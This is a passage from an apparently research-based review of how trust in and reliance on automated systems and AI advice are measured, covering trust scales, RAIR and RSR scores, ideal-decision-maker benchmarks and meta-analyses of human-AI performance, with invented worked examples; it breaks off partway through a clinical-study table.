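Trust scores depend partly on which questions are asked. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the 12-statement scale skews answers towards positive ratings. The distrust statements may contribute to this, because "deceptive" is a strong word for a system that is merely inaccurate, and anyone who rejects it gets a high trust score once the answer is reversed. In the video experiment, the reversed distrust answers averaged about one point higher than the trust answers for all four systems, including the car that seemed to ignore a pedestrian. A different mix of statements would have produced a different score for the same car.

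The scale also has no natural zero, so a score of 6 does not mean twice as much trust as a score of 3. A higher score is not always better, because 5.2 may be dangerously high if the car is unreliable. A regulator could set a sensible target only if it already knew how trustworthy the car was and what score matched that level of trustworthiness, and nobody has worked out how to convert one to the other.

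Evaluators could ask people to estimate what percentage of the time the system is right, then compare their estimates with its actual accuracy. This might reveal misplaced trust, but it would not necessarily predict how people use the system. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an earlier study in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it.

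Scores are more useful for comparisons. If similar people rate two versions of a system on the same scale at the same point in a test, most of the bias should affect both versions equally. The timing matters because trust changes with experience. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives and found changes that a single rating at the end would have missed.

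### A trust slider that is always open

Answering 12 questions interrupts a task, so researchers who want to follow trust from moment to moment often ask a single question. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, let people answer whenever they liked. The 65 participants, mostly students, directed a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station by choosing a coloured block for it to pick up and a place on a rack to put it. They rated their trust on a slider from 0 to 100 below the video feed. The instructions asked them to adjust the slider throughout but did not define trust.

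Each participant completed ten trials of four grasps. One of two algorithms, chosen at random and named on the screen, controlled the arm in each trial. Gamma always put the blocks in the right place, and Echo put them in the wrong place half the time.

When participants moved the slider, they raised it by an average of 16.3 points under Gamma and lowered it by 14.7 under Echo. The standard deviations were about twice as large as these averages, so many individual moves were probably in the opposite direction. Some of this is expected because Echo was right half the time. The averages cover only the 556 of 2,061 grasps in which someone moved the slider, so they do not show the effect of a typical grasp.

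Most ratings came during the last grasp of a trial. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people wanted to see more of the robot's work before judging it. But people also had no deadline then, whereas after each of the first three grasps the robot soon started on the next block. Within a grasp, people mostly waited for the result before rating. In the researchers' statistical model, the rate of rating rose about sevenfold once the robot had placed the block, and about tenfold in the last grasp.

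In a survey afterwards, participants named accuracy or the placement of the blocks as an influence on their ratings in 85% of responses. The slider therefore seems to have measured mainly how well people thought the robot was doing. One participant moved it to see whether that would affect the robot, and another was unsure what trust meant.

With an open slider, researchers can link a change in trust to the event that caused it, which they cannot do with a questionnaire at the end. But if someone leaves the slider alone, researchers cannot tell whether that person's trust is unchanged or they are too busy to report a change. Prompting people would solve this but bring back the interruptions.

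### Signals from the body

Physiological measures do not require people to answer questions. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the skin can detect when a person becomes more alert or tense. Researchers also use heart rate and pupil size. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, decided against using such signals to measure trust because they reflect arousal, and therefore stress. A pilot's heart may race because the autopilot is behaving oddly or because the weather is bad, and heart rate alone does not show which.

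Gaze is more directly connected with trust, since people who doubt a system have a reason to watch it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust ratings and how much people looked at the automation, and suggests that gaze may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because the average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total. Even a correlation of −.31 means that trust ratings account for only about 10% of the variation in monitoring. A driver may also stop watching an automated system because of a distraction, such as a phone call.

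### How CERTAIN combines the measures

Since each kind of measure is ambiguous, some evaluators use several together. CERTAIN is an EU research project on safety assurance for automated and connected vehicles. Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, describe its framework, which covers safety, trustworthiness, acceptance and comfort. Project partners proposed measures in a workshop, and human-factors experts then refined them and grouped them under five headings. Examples include:

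| What the project assesses | What people report | Gaze and physiology | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the traffic situation | Trust in the car during specific events | – | Answer questions about the situation correctly |
| Awareness of which driving mode is on | Ratings of trust, safety and workload | – | Name the active mode; respond to requests |
| Mental load | – | Heart rate variability, pupil size, time with eyes off the road | Perform a second task |
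| Surprise at what the car does | Confusion or uncertainty | Where people look when the car does something unexpected | Take action in time |
| Acceptability before use | Expected usefulness and ease of use | – | – |

The project plans to test these measures on complete journeys, unscheduled handovers of control and software updates. Combining the measures could clear up some ambiguities. If a driver reports high trust, looks away from the road and wrongly believes the car is in charge, the trust is probably misplaced. The same rating from a driver who knows which mode is on would be less worrying.

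The framework has no rule for interpreting measures that conflict, such as when a driver reports high trust but never stops watching the car. Its judgement of whether a system is trustworthy also depends partly on the driver's awareness, mental load and acceptance. A driver could score well on all three in a car with an undiscovered fault, so the framework needs separate evidence about how the car performs.

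Trust also has no obvious pass mark. Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan write in *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility* that current guidelines often lack definitions, measurement methods and threshold values. The project intends to set pass/fail criteria for its interfaces, which is easier for measures such as timing than for trust. For example, one earlier proposal would require a lane-keeping system to tell the driver within 0.5 seconds that it has gone on stand-by.

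### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. The average was about .15, so trust ratings accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in reliance. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. The highest came from six people, and another correlation from the same study was −.16.

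Measurement error explains only part of the weak correlation between trust ratings and behaviour. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.94 and the measures of behaviour only 0.5, correcting for both would raise the correlation from 0.15 to about 0.22.

These correlations compare people with one another. When systems were compared instead, the studies that Patton reviewed tended to find both more trust and more use where the automation was more reliable. Trust ratings may therefore help to predict which of two systems people will use more, even if they are little help in predicting which people will use a given system. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) likewise conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

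Mixing the two kinds of comparison can mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who used an AI fact-checker with different kinds of explanation. Across all participants, trust correlated at .425 with following its advice. Within the three groups the paper reports separately, the correlations were −.35, −.17 and −.35. This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also followed the advice more often. The overall figure would then reflect differences between versions of the fact-checker and be a poor guide to what an individual user will do.

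Scales that ask about a specific kind of system may predict behaviour somewhat better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a new scale on 146 people whose first decision about how urgently to seek care differed from the AI's. This was sensible, because people who already agree with the advice cannot show reliance on it. The new scale's trust statements correlated at .35 with moving towards the AI's advice, compared with .24 for the older 12-statement scale and .07 for a measure of general willingness to trust. The margins of error for .35 and .24 overlap, so the advantage over the older scale is uncertain. The kind of trust may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted reliance.

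Other studies found no link. Ranes and colleagues had 17 US Army aviators juggle four simulated flight tasks, with automation available for each, and fill in the 12-statement scale after every trial. The aviators' scores did not predict how much they used the automation. They switched it on more often for some tasks than for others, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a weak link, since reliably detecting a correlation of .15 takes about 350 people.

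In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a ten-question score for trust in AI did not correlate with how much people followed a face-matching system. The score had an alpha of 0.84, so a reliable scale can still fail to predict behaviour. However, the researchers measured how much people followed the system by how much it improved their accuracy, which also depends on skill.

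Even when trust predicts reliance, it may not predict appropriate reliance. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists relied on an AI's advice. Those with more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Higher trust seems to have made them follow the AI more in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

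The evidence is mixed on whether trust ratings of individual recommendations predict behaviour better. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* gave lower trust ratings to wrong recommendations than to correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. These are group results, so they do not show that any clinician knowingly accepted an error.

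Studies of what people intend to do give much more favourable results. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system. Participants read a short description of an imaginary system, then answered questions about trust and intention one after the other, on similar seven-point scales. With this design, the two sets of answers would probably agree closely even if neither predicted behaviour. An evaluator who has measured only intentions should not present them as evidence of use.

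### Why keep asking?

Trust scores are weakly linked to reliance, which is a good reason not to use them in place of behavioural data. But attitudes may still affect whether people adopt a system. A simulator study that requires every participant to use the automation cannot show how many would have bought the car or turned the feature on.

Trust also affects what it is like to work with a system. Patton describes two operators who depend on the same automation because their workload leaves them no choice. The one who distrusts it may feel more stress and check it more often, and so do worse on other tasks. Recording how long each operator had the automation on would not reveal this difference.

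Asking people can also reveal why they behave as they do. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students, who also thought aloud while judging answers from AI and from people. The students had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it was socially easier than asking an expert. A university that saw only the heavy use might try to lower students' already low trust in AI, when making human experts easier to approach would probably reduce that use more.

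The same applies when people ignore good advice. The Kenyan clinical officers seem to have relied too little on their system, but their recorded decisions cannot show whether they doubted the advice, lacked the time or medicines to act on it, or thought it did not fit the patient. More evidence of the system's accuracy might help if they doubted the advice, but would do little otherwise.

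## How is appropriate reliance calculated?

Trust ratings are a weak guide to behaviour, so researchers usually measure reliance by recording what people do. The simplest measure is how often people agree with the system, but this includes cases where they reached the same answer on their own, such as when a doctor recognises measles before seeing that diagnosis on the screen. To calculate appropriate reliance, a researcher therefore needs to know what the person would have decided without the advice.

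### Deciding twice

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance with a two-step protocol, in which a person decides on a case, sees the system's advice, and decides again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a protocol of this kind. The protocol comes from research on how people take advice from one another, and its older name is the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

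Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, with advice from an AI. The numbers are invented:

| First decision and advice | Cases | What the doctor does after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Keeps the answer every time |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer every time |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 18, keeps a wrong answer in 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Keeps a right answer in 4, switches in 6 |

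The doctor's first decisions are right in 65 cases and the AI's advice is right in 85. The doctor's final decisions are right in 55 + 18 + 4 = 77 cases. The advice therefore improves the doctor's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the AI alone would have been 8 points more accurate than the doctor with advice.

If the doctor had seen the advice from the start and reached the same final decisions, a researcher would find that the doctor accepted 73 of the 85 correct recommendations (86%) and 11 of the 15 wrong ones (73%). The difference comes entirely from cases in which the doctor would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice, so it doesn't show that the doctor can tell good advice from bad. When the doctor's own judgement differed from the AI's, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 60% of the time, whether the advice was right (18 of 30) or wrong (6 of 10).

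Without the first decisions, the researcher also could not work out how many errors the AI had caused. The doctor accepted wrong advice 11 times, but had already made the same mistake in five of those cases. The doctor gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice in only six. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) consider this difference especially important ethically. It should also matter to a regulator who wants to know what harm a new system would add.

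Some useful calculations are still possible when people see the advice from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what accuracy to expect in yes-or-no tasks from someone who accepts advice without any regard to its quality. If the AI's accuracy is p and the person accepts a share A of its recommendations, the expected accuracy is:

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

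The doctor ends up agreeing with the AI in 84 cases, so the formula gives 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.15, or about 74%. The doctor's 77% is slightly better, which is consistent with the 60% figures above. The doctor knows something about fractures, so the first decisions carry some information, but when the AI disagrees, the doctor cannot tell whose answer is better.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person who overrides an AI too often cannot beat it, however good their judgement. If the AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, at most 15 overrides can correct an error, so a person who overrides it more than 30 times must introduce more errors than they correct.

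### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers label these combinations and found three approaches, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The last column counts the doctor's cases.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases |
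|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
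| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 55 |

The traditional view, which ten of the 22 studies used, leaves out the first decision. Every row that ends in a right decision counts as appropriate reliance, so in a yes-or-no task the share of appropriate reliance equals the final accuracy. This method counts the doctor as relying appropriately in 55 cases where the AI only confirmed a right answer, and as over-relying in five cases where the AI had no part in the mistake.

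Another ten studies used the appropriateness view. It leaves out the four combinations in which the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree, because such cases cannot show reliance (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Schemmer and colleagues also doubt that the result has anything to do with reliance when a person abandons an answer the AI has just confirmed.

This is reasonable, but it discards 60 of the doctor's 100 cases, including the five shared mistakes. The shared mistakes may matter for safety, because a doctor who sees the AI confirm a wrong answer may become surer of it and not ask a colleague. Comparing the confidence ratings from before and after the advice could reveal this increase in confidence.

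Only two studies used the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure whether technology improves or worsens people's decisions. It keeps all eight combinations, but some of its labels are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to right advice, which the other views treat as correct behaviour. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this view uses odds ratios instead of proportions. One simple odds ratio for the doctor would compare the odds of a right decision after the advice (77 to 23) with the odds before it (65 to 35). The ratio is about 1.8, so the AI's overall influence is good, even though it caused six new errors.

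### Two scores, read together

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the appropriateness view in two scores. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases with a wrong first decision and right advice, and is the share in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases with a right first decision and wrong advice, and is the share in which the person holds firm. For the doctor:

RAIR = 18 / 30 = 0.60

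RSR = 4 / 10 = 0.40

Neither score means much alone, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Anyone who switches at a fixed rate, whatever the quality of the advice, has scores that add up to 1. The doctor's scores add up to exactly 1, so the doctor is no more likely to switch to good advice than to bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) combines the scores into a ratio, RAIR / (1 − RSR), which compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that a person doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong, and the doctor's is 0.60 / 0.60 = 1. The ratio can hide large differences in how much people use the AI. It is 1.5 for a person who follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, but also for one who barely uses the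 AI, following right advice 15% of the time and wrong advice 10% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. It gives each person one score for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and another for the tendency to accept advice. The doctor's ability score is zero, and the other score shows a slight tendency to accept. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a stronger tendency to accept improves the results. For a doctor who cannot tell right advice from wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of switching to the AI's answer would add 2 points of accuracy, up to the AI's own 85%.

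RAIR and RSR can mislead when read separately. Schemmer and colleagues, who devised the scores, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Among those who saw only the advice, RAIR was 0.30 and RSR was 0.72, which means they followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time. They seem to have mostly ignored the AI, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI, and followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. This suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

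RSR is also hard to measure precisely when the AI is good. The doctor's score depends on ten cases, so one different decision would change it by 0.10, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. To address this, the hotel study used a set of reviews on which the AI was right half the time, although its real accuracy was 86%. Bo and colleagues also gave good and bad advice equally often. This balance provides enough cases for both scores, but participants work with a much worse AI than the real one and may become more sceptical if they notice. The final accuracy in such a study therefore does not predict accuracy in use.

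### When the pair beats both of its members

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The two scores show what this requires. Let CA be the number of cases in which only the AI is right at first, and IA the number in which only the person is. The pair beats the AI if:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

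The left side is the number of AI errors the person corrects, and the right side is the number of times the person rejects correct advice. For the doctor, these are 4 and 12, so the pair scores 8 points below the AI alone. To beat the AI with the same RSR, the doctor would have to switch to its answer in at least 27 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, instead of 18.

The inequality compares the pair only with the AI. For the pair to beat the person too, RAIR × CA must exceed (1 − RSR) × IA. The doctor meets this second condition easily, by 18 to 6, but it is the harder of the two conditions when the person is more accurate than the AI.

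### Answers other than yes or no

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. This happened in Bo and colleagues' study, which used five-option questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They counted it as correct self-reliance when a participant kept a wrong answer instead of switching to the AI's different wrong answer, because switching would not have helped. Schemmer and colleagues' RSR leaves such cases out, so the two versions of RSR are not comparable. Bo and colleagues' participants started with a wrong answer 64% of the time, so they were probably still wrong in many of the cases counted as correct self-reliance.

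For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 jellybeans, the AI estimates 800 and the person settles on 700, the weight is 0.5 because the person moved half the distance to the AI's estimate. Bo and colleagues used a similar jar and had to decide how large a move counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials when any move towards it counted, 60.7% when only moves of more than half the distance counted, and 32.7% when the move had to cover almost the whole distance.

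The measure also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant who guessed 600 and received advice of 544 changed the estimate to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped such outliers. They also treated advice within about 10% of the first estimate as agreement, since a person might see little difference between 700 and 750.

### Relying the wrong amount or on the wrong cases

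*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the traditional measures. If a human-AI pair does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet the accuracy is often lost because the person accepted wrong advice, which counts as relying too much. The doctor, for example, was 77% accurate against the AI's 85%, but accepted 11 of its 15 wrong recommendations.

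Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary agent sees the case, the person's first decision, the advice and any explanation, and then chooses whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. The framework uses five quantities, shown here for the doctor on the assumption that the ideal decision-maker can always tell which answer is right:

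| Quantity | Definition | Doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI | 24 / 40 = 60% |
| Baseline | Accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher | 85% |
| Benchmark | Accuracy of the ideal decision-maker | 55 + 30 + 10 = 95% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did | 55 + 24 + 10 = 89% |
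| Behavioural performance | Accuracy the person actually reached | 77% |

The mis-reliant benchmark is 89% because the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI exactly 24 times, and does so only in cases where the AI is right. In the other 16 disagreements, the decision-maker keeps the doctor's answer, which is right in ten and wrong in six.

Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two losses. They measure both against the most that combining the person and the AI could add, which is the benchmark minus the baseline, or 10 points here:

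Reliance loss = (95 − 89) / 10 = 0.6

Discrimination loss = (89 − 77) / 10 = 1.2

The losses add up to more than 1 because the doctor performed below the baseline. In percentage points, the doctor lost 6 by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%, so by this definition the doctor under-relies on it.

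These results depend heavily on what the ideal decision-maker can know. Suppose that when the doctor and the AI disagree, nothing in the X-rays or the advice indicates which of them is right. The best policy is then to follow the AI every time, so the benchmark falls to 85%, the same as the baseline. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI in 60% of disagreements would score 77% on average, as the doctor did. The two losses are now undefined, because combining the doctor and the AI cannot improve on the baseline. In percentage points, all 8 points lost come from following the AI too rarely, and none from poor discrimination.

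The remedy would also differ. In the first situation, training or better explanations could help the doctor recognise the AI's mistakes. In the second, they would be useless, and the hospital would get better decisions by telling the doctor to accept the AI's advice.

Real tasks lie in between, and researchers have to estimate the benchmark. Scoring the ideal decision-maker as if it knew how each case would turn out gives only an upper limit, because outcomes depend partly on luck that no decision-maker could foresee. For a lower limit, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and test it on data they had set aside.

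They re-analysed several earlier experiments in this way. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In a 2019 hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on it, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from human judgement.

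Researchers who use different definitions can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, an earlier paper on RAIR and RSR, treated a score below 0.5 in a yes-or-no task as worse than guessing. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the share of advice a person accepts with the AI's accuracy. For the doctor:

| Definition | Doctor's result | Verdict |
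|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | Accepts 73% of wrong advice, rejects 14% of right advice | Mainly over-reliance |
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | RSR of 0.40 is below 0.5; RAIR of 0.60 is above it | Over-reliance |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Accepts 84% of advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time | Very slight under-reliance |
| Guo and colleagues | Follows the AI in 60% of disagreements; the ideal is 75% or more | Under-reliance |

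A manufacturer's claim that its users do not over-rely therefore means little to a regulator without the definition and the underlying counts.

### Judging reliance with hindsight

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by how a case turned out. Suppose two people with identical finances apply for a loan. The AI predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer accepts the advice both times. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, though nothing distinguished the two when the officer decided.

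Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate when it is expected to do better than the person would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and their reliance is still appropriate if the AI then makes one of its rare mistakes. Guo and colleagues quantify this idea with an ideal decision-maker.

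The objection is strong when someone wants to blame a person for a single decision, but weaker when an evaluator compares two versions of a system on the same cases, since luck should affect both about equally. Even then, if outcomes are partly random, nobody can reach 1 on both RAIR and RSR, so scores that look mediocre may be close to the best possible.

If a doctor has no way to spot an AI's errors, the right strategy is to accept all of its advice. The doctor's reliance would be faultless when graded by strategy, but a regulator could not count the doctor as protection against those errors.

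Perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them recognise every correct answer, and they sort the other images themselves. Avery is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI, while Blake goes from 50% to 55%. Both follow the AI exactly when it is right, so an evaluator who reported only their reliance would miss the 27-point difference in their accuracy.

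### Does the first decision distort the second?

People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it, an effect called anchoring. They may also have thought harder about the case than if they had seen the advice first. Either effect would make them follow the AI less, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that anchoring may partly explain the low RAIR in their hotel study. Bo and colleagues see the extra thought as an advantage, because paid volunteers who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the task, which can inflate measured over-reliance. Which protocol is more realistic depends on the job. A student may try a problem before asking a chatbot, but in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

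Guo and colleagues re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others predicted first and could then revise. Those who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people judge when to rely on the AI. If so, a two-step study could overstate how well people will use a system that shows its advice immediately.

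Evaluators can avoid asking people for a first decision. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Tejeda and colleagues, who built a statistical model that infers how people rely on advice they see from the start, and tested it on people classifying everyday images. The model estimates what people would have decided alone, so the accuracy of its results depends on its assumptions. People using some systems may also make a first decision as part of their normal work. In the Kenyan trial, the language model commented on what clinical officers had done, so the patient record could contain a decision from before the advice.

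### When the right answer is late, disputed or missing

All these calculations need a ground truth. For a loan, it may not be known for years, and by then other events, such as the borrower losing a job, will have affected the outcome.

An expert panel can supply an answer sooner, but even a few mistakes by the panel can distort the scores, because the scores use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a doctor switches to the AI's answer in all 30 cases where only the AI is right and keeps their own in all ten where only the doctor is right. If the panel gets four of these 40 cases wrong, two of each kind, RAIR falls from 1 to 28/30, or 0.93, and RSR falls from 1 to 8/10, or 0.80. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the doctor gives in to a fifth of the AI's errors.

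These measures are also hard to apply to open-ended advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly tested them on tasks with fixed answers, where people either accept the advice or reject it. Text from a language model can be partly right, and people can use only part of it, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did. None of the eight combinations describes partial use. An evaluator could score each recommendation separately, but would then need to decide how much each one matters, since ignoring a warning about a drug is worse than ignoring a suggestion about wording.

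Sometimes there is no right answer, as when experienced medics disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with those they have. Researchers can still measure the system's influence by counting how often its advice changes a medic's mind, but without a ground truth they cannot classify any change as over-reliance or appropriate reliance.

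## What have experiments on people using AI advice found?

Most experiments on AI advice use tasks with known answers, so researchers can compare the scores of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. People usually do better with advice than without it, but on average they still do worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

### Do people and AI do better together?

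Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone, so on average there was no complementary performance.

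Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and found similar results. People using AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

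Both shortfalls are probably a little exaggerated, because the analysts identified the better performer from the same results they used for the comparison, and the one that came out ahead was sometimes lucky. This matters most where the person and the AI perform about equally well.

The 2024 analysis found a large difference depending on who was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks:

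| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated and that people always end up with one of the two answers. When only one of the two was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time for birds, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own. For hotel reviews, they chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI.

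If this pattern holds, then as AI improves, people will gain more from using it over working alone, but they will also more often do worse with it than the AI would have done by itself. Recent medical studies may already show this. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. The AI's lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large difference either way.

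The relevant comparison depends on the choice a regulator faces. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, the comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, and there is good evidence that AI helps. A review of cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without. They also cleared more of the patients without cancer (87% with AI and 82% without), but the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

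The kind of task matters too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results with some division of labour, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

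### How high agreement hid poor reliance

Pooled scores measure how well people did, but not how they used the advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how clinicians used AI advice in four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions. It reports a total of 330 clinicians, although its descriptions of the individual studies add up to 314. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and decided again.

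| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Wrong when they agreed | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Changed their decision after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Self-anchoring score | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

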